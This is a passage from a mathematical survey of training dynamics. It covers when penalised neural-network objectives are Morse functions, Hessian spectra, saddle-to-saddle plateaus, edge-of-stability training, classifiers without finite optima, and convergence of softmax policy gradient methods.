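| Σ εᵢθᵢ² with generic coefficients εᵢ | Morse | Morse |
| ε Σ θᵢ² | not Morse, if the layers are wide enough and ε is small | conjectured to be Morse |
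| ε times the product of the squared norms of the layers' weight matrices | not Morse or Morse–Bott | not Morse or Morse–Bott |

The first result holds for any architecture and any smooth loss, and follows from a theorem that Antonio Lerario published in 2014. The proof resembles the one for linear tilts. At a critical point with no zero weights, εᵢ = (∂J/∂θᵢ)/(2θᵢ) for every i, and the right-hand sides define a map F from weights to coefficients. The derivative of F at such a point is the Hessian of the penalised objective with its i-th row divided by 2θᵢ, so it is singular exactly when the critical point is degenerate. By Sard's theorem, degenerate critical points of this kind occur only for a measure-zero set of coefficients.

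If some weights are zero at the critical point, their coefficients drop out of the gradient there but remain on the diagonal of the Hessian. For almost every choice of these coefficients, the Hessian's determinant is nonzero.

Dhagash Mehta, Tianran Chen, Tingting Tang and Jonathan Hauenstein had already proved in 2021 that, for deep linear networks and almost all coefficients, every critical point with no zero weights is isolated and nondegenerate. Bottman and colleagues extended this to nonlinear networks and removed the restriction to nonzero weights. Neither result covers ordinary weight decay, which sets all εᵢ equal, because such choices form a line of measure zero in the space of coefficients.

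For linear networks, equal decay does fail, for the same reason as in the vector example. Bottman and colleagues consider a fully connected network with squared error whose hidden layers have at least two units and are at least as wide as the input and output layers. They also assume that no constant function fits the data best. Rotating the units of a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights. For small ε, the weights into and out of that layer are not all zero at a global maximum, so the rotations produce a continuous set of global maxima.

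For nonlinear networks, Bottman and colleagues conjecture that equal decay gives a Morse function if there are enough data points. The conjecture still appears to be open. Nonlinearity alone is not enough, because some nonlinear networks have a rotational symmetry. For example, if the activation function is z² and the outgoing weights are fixed at 1, the output is |Wx|², where W is the matrix of incoming weights. Rotating the hidden units changes neither |Wx|² nor the sum of squares of W. Bottman and colleagues consider networks with trainable outgoing weights, which break this symmetry except where the outgoing weights are equal.

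*Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks* (Milne, 2019) proves that, for ReLU networks with weight decay, local optima are isolated within a certain open set of weights. Under some conditions, this set contains all the global optima.

The product penalty, proposed by Mengjia Xu and colleagues, fails in networks with at least two hidden layers because of critical points that Cooper found in 2020. At these points, two hidden layers have zero incoming weights and biases, the output layer has zero weights, and the output bias equals the mean label, so the network gives the same output for every input. To second order, a small change in the weights shifts all the outputs equally, so the Hessian has curvature only in directions that change this constant. The penalty is zero to second order because at least three of the norms in the product are zero. The critical points do not fill all the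 flat directions, so J is not even Morse–Bott.

### Convergence without the Morse property

A linear network with equal weight decay can be free of non-strict saddles even though its maxima are not isolated. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) gives a formula for every critical point of deep linear factorisation with weight decay. The formula contains freely chosen rotations between the layers, so critical points generally come in continuous families. Yet every critical point is either a local maximum of J or a strict saddle, unless the product of the decay coefficients takes one of finitely many special values.

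The penalized three-weight objective −(abc − 1)²/2 − ε(a² + b² + c²)/2 has a strict saddle and a maximum on the positive diagonal a = b = c when 0 < ε < 3/256^(1/3) ≈ 0.47. At the upper threshold they merge into a non-strict saddle at a ≈ 0.63, and above it they vanish.

J is a polynomial that tends to −∞ in all directions, so every trajectory of the gradient flow is bounded and converges to a single critical point. Away from the special values, almost every trajectory therefore converges to a local maximum, although J is not a Morse function. With three or more layers, that maximum may be the all-zero network.

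### A proved nondegenerate case: attention-based PCA

An attention layer, the main component of transformer networks, replaces each input vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the prompt. Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, study a simplified layer with a single trainable vector m, which determines the weights through products of the form (x·m)(m·x′). They train it to reconstruct Gaussian input vectors with covariance matrix Σ. As the prompt length tends to infinity, and with the scale factor in the softmax set to 1, the objective becomes

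J(m) = −tr Σ + 2B − AB, with A = mᵀΣm and B = mᵀΣ²m.

Suppose that Σ has distinct eigenvalues σ₁ > … > σ_d > 0 with unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d. Then J has 2d + 1 critical points, all nondegenerate. The origin is a minimum, the two points ±u₁/√σ₁ are global maxima, and the points ±uⱼ/√σⱼ with j > 1 are strict saddles. Gradient flow from almost every starting point therefore leads to the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. For long enough finite prompts, the critical points in any sufficiently large ball have the same structure and are also nondegenerate.

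The model avoids the usual sources of degeneracy. It has no rescaling symmetry because it uses one vector where a standard layer has separate key and query matrices. The distinct eigenvalues rule out rotational symmetry. The only remaining symmetry, m → −m, is discrete. At the maxima, the curvature along uⱼ for j ≥ 2 is −2σⱼ(σ₁ − σⱼ), so the problem is badly conditioned when the two largest eigenvalues are close. With σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1.99, κ is at least 800. If σ₁ = σ₂, the maxima form a circle.

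Kuehn and Kuntz (2026), in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, show that, for almost all weights, the output of certain networks is a Morse function of the input. This does not imply that the loss is a Morse function of the weights.

### Measured Hessian spectra

In experiments, most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network consistently lie near zero, and a few are much larger. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that having more parameters than examples cannot fully explain this, because most eigenvalues stay near zero even when there are far more examples than parameters. He relates the eigenvalues near zero to a nearby reference network whose Hessian is highly symmetric. For data from 15 Gaussian clusters, this symmetry leaves only 29 of the reference Hessian's eigenvalues away from zero. Returning to the original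 network breaks the symmetry and splits repeated eigenvalues.

Kühn and Rosenow instead trace the cluster to the symmetries of linear networks, which the ReLU function breaks only weakly. They replaced ReLU with a function that multiplies negative inputs by 1 − s, so that s = 0 gives a linear network and s = 1 gives ReLU. In a two-layer model, the curvatures that are zero at s = 0 grew in proportion to s² until s was nearly 1.

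Kühn and Rosenow also trained a network with 410,880 weights on the CIFAR-10 images, where it reached 53% test accuracy. Treating the network as linear predicts 900 directions of high curvature, about 0.2% of the total. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues had almost no overlap with the flat directions of the linear network. The separation was this sharp only when the inputs were rescaled so that 100 directions in the data dominated, and it was blurred with the original inputs. They note that training did not end at an exact critical point.

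A critical point is degenerate only if its Hessian has an eigenvalue that is exactly zero. Rescaling the 256 hidden neurons gives exact zeros at every critical point where the neurons have nonzero weights, but most of the other eigenvalues in the cluster could be small and nonzero. In one of Arjevani's regression examples, some clusters of eigenvalues of the loss Hessian are close to zero but positive. Numerical spectra alone therefore cannot show whether J is a Morse function, although they do show that the condition number for gradient ascent would be very large in either case.

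The largest models are even harder to classify. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI language model with 120 billion parameters. They ran only ten iterations of the Lanczos method, which approximates eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products. Ten iterations are far too few to count zero eigenvalues. They found very large positive curvatures of J, so the model was not near a local maximum of the objective they measured. They call the result only indicative because they did not know the model's training data.

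### Measuring the degree of degeneracy

The number of zero eigenvalues does not show how J changes at higher orders along the flat directions. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can compute the same function, uses a finer measure called the learning coefficient, λ. Near a maximum θ*, the volume of the region where J is within g of J(θ*) shrinks like g^λ as g tends to zero, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller λ means a more degenerate maximum.

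At a nondegenerate maximum in d dimensions, the region is approximately an ellipsoid with axes proportional to √g, so its volume scales as g^(d/2) and λ = d/2. On a Morse–Bott surface with r perpendicular directions, λ = r/2. λ can also differ between maxima whose Hessians are both zero. At the origin, it is 1/4 for −x⁴ and 1/2 for −x²y².

For the two-weight objective, λ is 1/2 without weight decay and 1 with any decay 0 < ε < 1. The larger exponent describes the volume only when g is well below ε, where the region is a small ellipse around each maximum. For larger g, the region is a long band around the hyperbola, and its area grows like √g up to a logarithmic factor. A decay of 10⁻⁴ makes this objective a Morse function but changes the exponent only for differences in J below about 10⁻⁴.

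## Where neural-network training departs from the theorems

Saddle avoidance requires only that the saddles be strict, so it can still hold when J is not Morse. The theorems also assume that J is twice differentiable, that the step size is small or generic, that the iterates converge and that the run can last forever. Neural-network training often violates these assumptions.

### ReLU networks

The ReLU function has a kink at zero, so J has no Hessian at some weights. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's example showed how much can go wrong without second derivatives: a quarter of the plane flowed to a point that was not a maximum. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, rule this out at most saddles for a small class of ReLU networks. The network has one input, N hidden neurons and one output,

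f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(wⱼx + bⱼ, 0),

and J is minus the squared error integrated over an interval. The target must be a straight line that is not horizontal.

A neuron is inactive if its ReLU is zero on the whole interval. The difficult saddles have a neuron that is just about to become active at one end of the interval. This neuron is inactive on one side of the saddle and active on a short stretch of the interval on the other side, so the gradient has a kink at the saddle.

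Gradient ascent never moves an inactive neuron, because the neuron's gradient is zero. A run that converges to such a saddle must therefore approach it from the active side. The update rule on the inactive side has no effect on the run, so in the proof Cheridito and colleagues replace it with a smooth continuation of the rule on the active side. The modified update has a symmetric Jacobian at the saddle with an eigenvalue above 1, so a version of the centre-stable manifold theorem applies. The gradient is also a piecewise rational function of the weights, so for almost every step size the Jacobian is singular only on a set of measure zero, which gives the Luzin property.

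The theorem shows that, for almost every step size, the set of starting points that converge to these saddles has measure zero. It excludes saddles where some neuron has wⱼ = bⱼ = 0 and some of the saddles where no neuron is active inside the interval.

For the target f(x) = x on [0, 1], J equals −1/(12(n + 1)⁴) for some even n ≤ N at any other critical point without such wⱼ = bⱼ = 0 neurons. The network's output there zigzags around the target with n evenly spaced kinks. With four neurons the possible values are about −0.083, −0.0010 and −0.00013. Cheridito and colleagues prove that for even N, almost every step size and almost every starting point, a run that converges to a value above −1/(12(N − 1)⁴) reaches the global maximum. With four neurons this threshold is about −0.0010. The critical values alone would give a threshold of −0.00013, and saddle avoidance lowers it.

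### Networks with and without poor local maxima

In this example, some of the points with value −0.083 are local maxima, and saddle-avoidance theorems do not rule out convergence to them. If every neuron is inactive at the start, gradient ascent changes only the constant c, which converges to 1/2, the best constant fit, for any step size below 1. Small changes to the other weights leave all the neurons inactive, so the basin of attraction has positive volume. A neuron whose wⱼ and bⱼ are independent standard normal draws is inactive on [0, 1] with probability 3/8. All the neurons are therefore inactive at the start in about 2% of runs with four neurons and in about one run in 18,000 with ten.

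In linear networks trained with squared error, every local maximum of J is global under mild assumptions on the data. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved this in 1989 for one hidden layer, and Kenji Kawaguchi proved it in 2016 for deeper networks. With one hidden layer, every saddle is also strict, which is enough to prove convergence from almost every start.

1. Gradient flow keeps W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant, where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices.
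2. J never falls, so the product W₂W₁ stays bounded if the inputs span the whole input space. Together with the constant difference, this bounds both matrices.
3. J is a polynomial, so the bounded trajectory converges to a single critical point by Łojasiewicz's theorem.
4. For almost every start that point is not a strict saddle, so it is a global maximum.

With two or more hidden layers, step 4 fails because some saddles are non-strict, although the flow may still avoid them.

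Splitting a neuron in two, as described earlier, turns a critical point of a narrow nonlinear network into a critical point of a wider one. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this construction to convolutional and attention layers. The best solution of a narrow network therefore becomes a critical point of every wider one. This point is a saddle under mild conditions, but it can be a local maximum, as it is for the constant fit with inactive neurons.

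### From saddle to saddle

Even when a run is certain to reach a global maximum, it may spend most of its time near saddles. Training that starts from small weights often shows long plateaus in J separated by sudden rises. Zhang and colleagues explain this pattern with invariant sets on which a network behaves as if it had fewer neurons, like the sets behind stochastic collapse.

Training from small initial weights begins near the saddle at the origin. The weights leave this saddle close to the invariant set with one effective neuron and approach the best solution on that set, which is a saddle of the full network's loss. They then leave that saddle close to the set with two effective neurons, and so on. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

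In a linear network with one hidden layer, the plateaus come from the data. Near the origin, the weights grow like e^(st) along each singular direction of the input-output correlation matrix, where s is that direction's singular value. If the weights start at size ε, then when the component for the largest singular value s₁ reaches order 1, the component for the second, s₂, is still about ε^(1−s₂/s₁).

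Zhang and colleagues trained linear networks with 100 hidden neurons on data whose three singular values summed to 1 and were proportional to 1, 2^(−k) and 3^(−k). Lowering k brought the values closer together and shortened the plateaus. At k = 0, where all three were equal, only the plateau at the origin remained.

For k = 1 the singular values are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and we can compute the timing if the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a direction. If both layers start with weight ε along that direction, then

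da/dt = 2a(s − a), a(0) = ε²,

and a reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/ε² − 1)/(2s). With ε = 10⁻⁴ the three directions emerge at about t = 16, 31 and 46. J starts at −0.20 and slows down near −0.054 and −0.017, the values at the two intermediate saddles. A run that stops at t = 24 has learned one direction out of three, and a test for lack of progress might well stop it there. With ε = 0.01 the times are about 8, 14 and 21, so a hundredfold increase in the initial weights only halves them. This logarithmic dependence is the same as in the escape-time formula for strict saddles.

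In simplified self-attention layers without a softmax, the differences between units at initialisation also matter. Near the origin, growth resembles dv/dt = v², so the largest unit grows much faster than the others. A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, when a unit that started at 0.008 has reached only 0.04. Adding attention heads brings the largest starting values closer together and shortened the plateaus in the experiments, whereas adding neurons to a linear network had little effect.

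In the same experiments, a larger random initialisation shortened the plateaus, because the run no longer started near an invariant set with few effective neurons. Small initial weights do not guarantee plateaus. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, the weights soon become nearly proportional to each other, but proportional weights do not form an invariant set for tanh, so nothing guides the run to the next saddle.

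### Plateaus in deeper networks

Depth lengthens the first plateau far more than small weights do in a two-layer network. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study networks whose first r layers start with weights of size ε while the others start at ordinary size. In the simplest version each layer has a single weight. While the output is small, the r small weights all equal w, and

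dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1),

where κ is the product of the other weights and Γ is the correlation between input and target. With κΓ = 1, the time for w to grow from ε to 0.1 is:

| Small layers r | Point near the start | Time, ε = 0.01 | Time, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not critical | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | strict saddle | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | non-strict saddle | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | non-strict saddle | 4,950 | 500,000 |

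For r ≥ 3 the time grows like 1/ε^(r−2) because J changes only at order r in the small weights, so the Hessian has no positive curvature to push the run away.

Rawal and DeWeese prove the same scaling for gradient flow on fully connected networks with a single output and a smooth activation such as tanh or GELU. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not the total depth. They tested the law for r from 1 to 6, with 12 random initialisations. For each r they fitted one constant at the smallest ε, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other values of ε. The theorem describes only the first escape, and it requires Γ > 0, so it does not cover targets with no linear correlation with the input.

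Rawal and DeWeese point out that training ends when the computing budget runs out, so the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned by then. An almost-sure guarantee about the limit gives no information about such a run.

In a deep ReLU network with L layers, J has no Taylor expansion at the origin, but its leading term there still scales with the L-th power of the weights. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, separate the size of the weight vector from its direction, as in the blow-up of a non-strict saddle. The direction settles first, and then the size grows. The escape time along a settled direction is logarithmic in the initial size for L = 2 and follows a power law for L > 2, as in smooth networks. They also prove that the deeper weight matrices are close to rank one in the fastest escape direction, and they conjecture that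 further saddles of increasing complexity follow.

According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data. No proof yet covers the whole of training in deeper networks.

### Training at the edge of stability

The theorems that guarantee a rise in J at every step assume a step size η that is small enough for the curvature. Let the sharpness S be the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the loss −J. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, a regime they called the edge of stability. At S = 2/η the factor 1 − ηS is −1, so the iterates jump back and forth along the sharpest direction.

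*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) reproduces the effect in three image classifiers trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. A fully connected network (156,710 weights) and a convolutional network (30,634 weights) were trained with η = 0.05, and a small vision transformer (153,322 weights) with η = 0.1. The sharpness levelled off at the predicted value of 2/η, which is 40 for the first two networks and 20 for the transformer. With longer training, the second and third largest curvatures of the fully connected network also reached 40.

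The edge of stability also appears with Adam, which adds momentum to gradient descent and rescales the step for each parameter. With the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, the corresponding threshold was 38/η, measured on a Hessian rescaled in the same way.

The runs do not diverge, because the oscillation lowers the sharpness. This can be calculated exactly for the function −(ab − 1)²/2. Let p = ab − 1 be the error. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each step of gradient ascent with step size η multiplies it by 1 − η²p². At a maximum, where ab = 1, the sharpness is a² + b², which falls as a² − b² shrinks towards zero. Large errors therefore move the run towards flatter maxima.

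With η = 0.1, the sharpness threshold is 20. Suppose a run starts at (4.6, 0.24), near a maximum with sharpness 21.2. The error changes sign at every step, and its size grows from 0.10 to 0.89 over 25 steps while J falls from −0.005 to −0.40. By then the sharpness has dropped to about 20. The oscillation dies out, and the run converges to a maximum near (4.32, 0.23) with sharpness 18.7.

In the neural networks, ordinary progress on J tends to push the sharpness up again. Regis and Chewi describe the resulting cycle, for one sharp direction, by two equations for the oscillation's amplitude s and the excess x = ηS − 2:

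ds/dt = xs, dx/dt = η(r − ηcs²/2).

Here r measures how fast climbing J raises the sharpness, and c is the squared length of the gradient of S. These are the equations of a predator-prey system. The amplitude grows while the sharpness is above the threshold and shrinks while it is below. Over a full cycle, x averages to zero, so the sharpness averages 2/η.

Gradient flow cannot reproduce training at the edge of stability. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the sharpness always stays below 2/η in the limit η → 0. Several new continuous models therefore include the oscillation that occurs at the edge. One of them, from *Edge Flow* (2026), reproduces the swings in sharpness and the sudden spikes in the loss.

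At the edge of stability, J no longer rises at every step. An oscillation of amplitude s along a direction of curvature −2/η lowers J by about s²/η from its value at the centre of the oscillation. The theorems that require η < 1/β or η < 2/β no longer apply, nor does the proof that the gradient tends to zero.

Saddle avoidance can survive, because Musat and Boumal's theorem covers almost every step size if J is twice continuously differentiable. But a run may settle into a cycle of two points instead of converging, as in the two-peak landscape with η = 1.1. Regis and Chewi build their analysis on a function that treats both outcomes alike, which in terms of J is

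J(θ) + J(θ′) + |θ − θ′|²/(2η).

Its critical points are exactly the pairs (θ, θ′) in which one step takes θ to θ′ and the next takes θ′ back to θ. If θ = θ′, then θ is an ordinary critical point of J.

### Classifiers with no finite optimum

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability on the correct label. For a linear classifier with labels yᵢ = ±1,

J(w) = −Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

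Suppose the data are separable, so that some w gives yᵢ w·xᵢ > 0 for every example. Multiplying this w by a growing constant raises J towards 0 without reaching it. The slope of J in the direction of this w is positive everywhere, so J has no critical points.

In a neural network with a linear output layer, scaling up that layer raises J wherever the network classifies every training example correctly, so no such point is critical. In that region, theorems about convergence to a local maximum apply only through their exception for runs in which the parameters grow without bound.

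With a single example, J(w) = −log(1 + e^(−w)), and gradient flow starting at w = 0 satisfies w + e^w = t + 1. The weight is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The gap to the supremum shrinks like 1/t, much slower than the geometric rate at a nondegenerate maximum. The curvature also shrinks like 1/t, so in this example it eventually stays below the stability limit 2/η.

In earlier results on cross-entropy, the weights diverge, but their direction approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of an optimisation problem. Bantzis and colleagues compare this with how the direction settles when the weights are near the origin.

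Weight decay restores a finite maximum. With the penalty 10⁻⁴w²/2, the single-example objective has one at w ≈ 7.2. It is nondegenerate, but its curvature is only about −0.0008, so with η = 0.1 the error near the maximum takes about 12,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. Overlapping classes also give a linear classifier a finite optimum, because very large weights would greatly increase the loss on the examples it misclassifies.

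### A benign landscape that does not prove convergence

A finite optimum and a landscape without poor local maxima are still not enough. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, study a single attention layer that learns to separate two classes from examples in its prompt. The inputs in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the means are m₁ and m₋₁. As the prompt length tends to infinity, the layer's score for an input x becomes

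g(x) = w·x + b + rσ(s₀ + s·x),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the class proportions fix s₀, and w, b, r and s are functions of the layer's parameters. The objective is minus the expected cross-entropy. The classes overlap, so the best score is a finite linear function w*·x + b*, and the layer can represent it exactly.

Gabet and colleagues prove that if m₁ ≠ −m₋₁, every critical point of J in the layer's own parameters is either a global maximum or a strict saddle. Almost every run that converges therefore reaches a global maximum. But runs may not converge, and the landscape does not keep them bounded.

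To show this, they let r = R grow and set s = c/R for a fixed vector c. For large R,

Rσ(s₀ + c·x/R) ≈ Rσ(s₀) + σ′(s₀) c·x.

The right-hand side is a constant plus a linear function of x, which suitable choices of b and w cancel. The score then tends to the optimal one and J tends to its maximum while r and b go to infinity. Even at moderate values, such as R = 10 and c·x = 1 with equally common classes, the score is off by only 0.0002. This construction shows that a high value of J does not confine the run to a bounded region, but it does not show that gradient flow ever follows such a path.

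Gabet and colleagues therefore analyse the flow directly. The optimal parameters form two families, one with r = 0 and one with s = 0. Near a point of the r = 0 family where s ≠ 0, J has the Morse–Bott property, and a run that starts close enough converges to an optimum exponentially fast. At points of the s = 0 family where r ≠ 0, the Hessian has as many extra flat directions as the input has dimensions, so the proof based on the Morse–Bott property does not apply, and convergence was much slower in their simulations.

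Their only global convergence theorem covers equally common classes with opposite means, m₁ = −m₋₁, a case that the landscape theorem excludes. It requires the flow to start in a subspace that it never leaves. In that subspace the sigmoid term stays zero, and a conserved difference between the norms of two parameter blocks keeps the flow from stalling.

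## Softmax policies and maxima at infinity

A linear classifier on separable data has no finite optimum, and neither do most softmax policies in reinforcement learning. A policy gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes each action a in each state s. After each action the agent receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ < 1. The objective J is the expected return when the starting state is drawn from a fixed distribution μ.

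Gradient ascent needs probabilities that depend smoothly on real parameters. The tabular softmax parameterisation has one parameter θ(s, a), a logit, for each pair of state and action, and sets

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(s, b)).

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the gradient as

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout.

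### Flat directions and a missing maximum

Adding the same number to all the logits of a state leaves the policy unchanged, so J is constant along at least one direction per state. Its Hessian is therefore singular at every θ, and no critical point of J can be nondegenerate.

We can remove this degeneracy by restricting θ to the space in which the logits of each state sum to zero. Gradient ascent never changes the sum of a state's logits, because the advantages in that state average to zero under the policy and its gradient components therefore add up to zero. Each policy with positive probabilities corresponds to exactly one point of this space.

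The missing maximum is a more serious problem. Suppose μ gives every state positive probability. Then d(s) and π(a|s) are always positive, so the gradient is zero only if every advantage is zero. By a lemma of Sham Kakade and John Langford, the difference in return between any policy and the current one is an average of the current policy's advantages, divided by 1 − γ, so if every advantage is zero, all policies have the same return. Therefore J either is constant or has no critical points.

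On the zero-sum space, a nonconstant J has no critical points, so it is a Morse function only trivially, as −e^(−x) is. The theorem that almost every bounded run converges to a maximum does not help, because every run is unbounded when the fixed step size is small enough.

*Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent admits or rejects jobs arriving at a queue. With the example's rewards and costs, the best policy admits a job exactly when at most two are in the system. Reaching this policy would require the admission logits for zero, one and two jobs to go to +∞ and the others to −∞.

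### Two actions with rewards 1 and 0.9

The simplest case has one state, γ = 0 and two actions with rewards 1 and 0.9. Let p be the probability of the better action and x its logit minus the other one, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and J = 0.9 + 0.1p. The gradient components are ±0.1p(1 − p), so under gradient flow

dx/dt = 0.2p(1 − p), dp/dt = 0.2p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about 0.2, so a flow starting from p = 0.001 takes about 1/(2 × 0.1 × 0.001) = 5,000 units of time to leave the plateau. The exact time to reach p = 1/2 is 5,064. Starting from p = 10⁻⁶, the flow takes about five million units.

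Escape time grows like log(1/offset) near a strict saddle, but like 1/offset on the softmax plateau. The equation dp/dt ∝ p² also governs the weights near the non-strict saddle of a network with three small layers. But the softmax plateau has no saddle at any finite θ, because p = 0 corresponds to x = −∞. The plateau comes from the parameterisation, since J is linear in p.

The policy approaches the optimum just as slowly. The equation for p is symmetric around 1/2, so p takes another 5,064 units of time to go from 1/2 to 0.999. In the long run the gap 0.1(1 − p) shrinks like 1/(2t).

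The natural policy gradient removes the plateau. It multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each parameter. For softmax policies the factors d(s) and π(a|s) cancel, and Agarwal and colleagues give the update as

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ).

In the example, dx/dt is then 0.1 at every p, so x rises from −6.9 to 0 in ln(1000)/0.1 ≈ 69 units of time. Starting from p = 10⁻⁶, it takes 138 units.

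### Optima on the boundary

Under the direct parameterisation the parameters are the probabilities, and ascent has to stay within the set of valid probabilities. An optimal deterministic policy sits on the boundary of this set, where the gradient need not vanish. In the two-action example the gradient with respect to the two probabilities is (1, 0.9) everywhere. Its component along the line of valid policies raises p at a rate of 0.05, so the flow from p = 0.001 reaches the optimum in about 20 units of time, where the constraint stops it. The Hessian is zero everywhere, so the curvature conditions for saddles and maxima are no use here.

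Agarwal and colleagues use a different property, gradient domination. For any policy π,

J* − J(π) ≤ (D/(1 − γ)) · max over policies π′ of (π′ − π)·∇J(π),

where J* is the optimal return. The mismatch coefficient D is the largest ratio between the time an optimal policy spends in a state and the probability of starting there. If D is finite, a policy from which no valid direction leads uphill is globally optimal. Projected gradient ascent moves along the gradient and then returns to the nearest valid policy. They prove that it comes within ε of the optimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². According to Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, Lin Xiao later improved this to 1/ε.

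The bound fails if the starting distribution misses important states. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain in which the agent always starts at the same end and must choose the right one of four actions in state after state to reach the only reward. If the policy chooses the right action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient and many higher derivatives are exponentially small in the length H of the chain. With H = 1,000, the gradient and the Hessian are both smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the return is at least 125 below the optimum. Methods that search for positive curvature would also fail there.

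### Global convergence without a maximum

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under the softmax parameterisation, the return from every state converges to its optimal value if μ gives every state positive probability, gradient ascent uses exact gradients, and η ≤ (1 − γ)³/8. This holds for every choice of initial parameters, not just almost every one. They leave open whether it also holds when μ gives some states zero probability.

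In the proof, the return from each state never falls, so the returns and the advantages converge. Suppose some action has a positive advantage in the limit. Since the gradient tends to zero, the probability of this action must tend to zero. But the gradient with respect to its logit has the same sign as its advantage, so the logit eventually only rises. Some other logit in the same state must therefore go to infinity. The rest of the proof shows that gradient ascent cannot leave any action with a positive advantage in the limit.

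Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, add a rate. For a single state with a unique best action a*, they prove

|∇J(θ)| ≥ π(a*) (J* − J(θ)).

This is a Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent s = 1, just outside the range that guarantees a path of finite length, and here the path is infinite. The gap J* − J is at most of order 1/(c²t) after t steps, where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives a* during the run. They also prove a matching lower bound of order 1/t, so this method cannot converge at a geometric rate.

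The constant c can be much smaller than the initial probability of a*. Mei and colleagues compare gradient flow from two initial policies over three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the best action reaches a probability of about 0.97 after 40 units of time. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the action with reward 0.9 has a probability of 0.96 by then, and the best action has 0.012.

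The probability of the best action then falls for a long time. The action's logit rises, but the gradient is weighted by probability, so the logit of the 0.9 action rises faster at first. The best action's probability is down to 0.0038 at t ≈ 800 and catches up with that of the 0.9 action only at t ≈ 3,050, or after about 7,600 steps with the step size of 2/5 that Mei and colleagues use. When there is only one state, a uniform start avoids the problem because the probability of the best action never falls.

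### An exponential lower bound

With many states, even a uniform start can lead to extremely long plateaus. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct problems with at most three actions per state in which ascent starts from the uniform policy, μ is uniform over the states and the gradients are exact. For γ > 0.96, enough states and any fixed step size η < (1 − γ)²/5, softmax policy gradient needs at least

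(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the average gap in return below 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The optimal return from the main states is close to 1. The mismatch coefficient is at most |S|, so poor coverage of the states is not the cause.

The construction is a chain of states whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). In each state the agent can stop and collect about half of the optimal return. The best action gives no immediate reward and moves the agent down the chain, so it is worth more than stopping only after the policy farther down has improved. Until then its advantage is negative, and gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability. A third action also gives about half the optimal return, with a small chance of moving the agent two places down the chain. Gradient ascent starts to favor this action before the best one and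 gives it most of the probability.

Suppose the policy at the state two places down needs T steps to improve. By then, the logits of the best action and of stopping are both −½ ln T, up to constants. The three logits sum to zero, so the third is about ln T, and the best action has probability about T^(−1/2)/T = T^(−1.5). The escape time grows like the inverse of this probability, so this state needs about T^1.5 steps.

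The first states in the chain already take about |S|/η steps, because each receives only a small share of the visits and so has a small gradient. If that is 10⁴ steps, the following waits are, ignoring constants, about 10⁶, 10⁹, 3 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10²⁰.

Each wait here is a power of an earlier one, whereas in the chain of strict saddles from Du and colleagues, each wait was only a constant factor longer than the one before.

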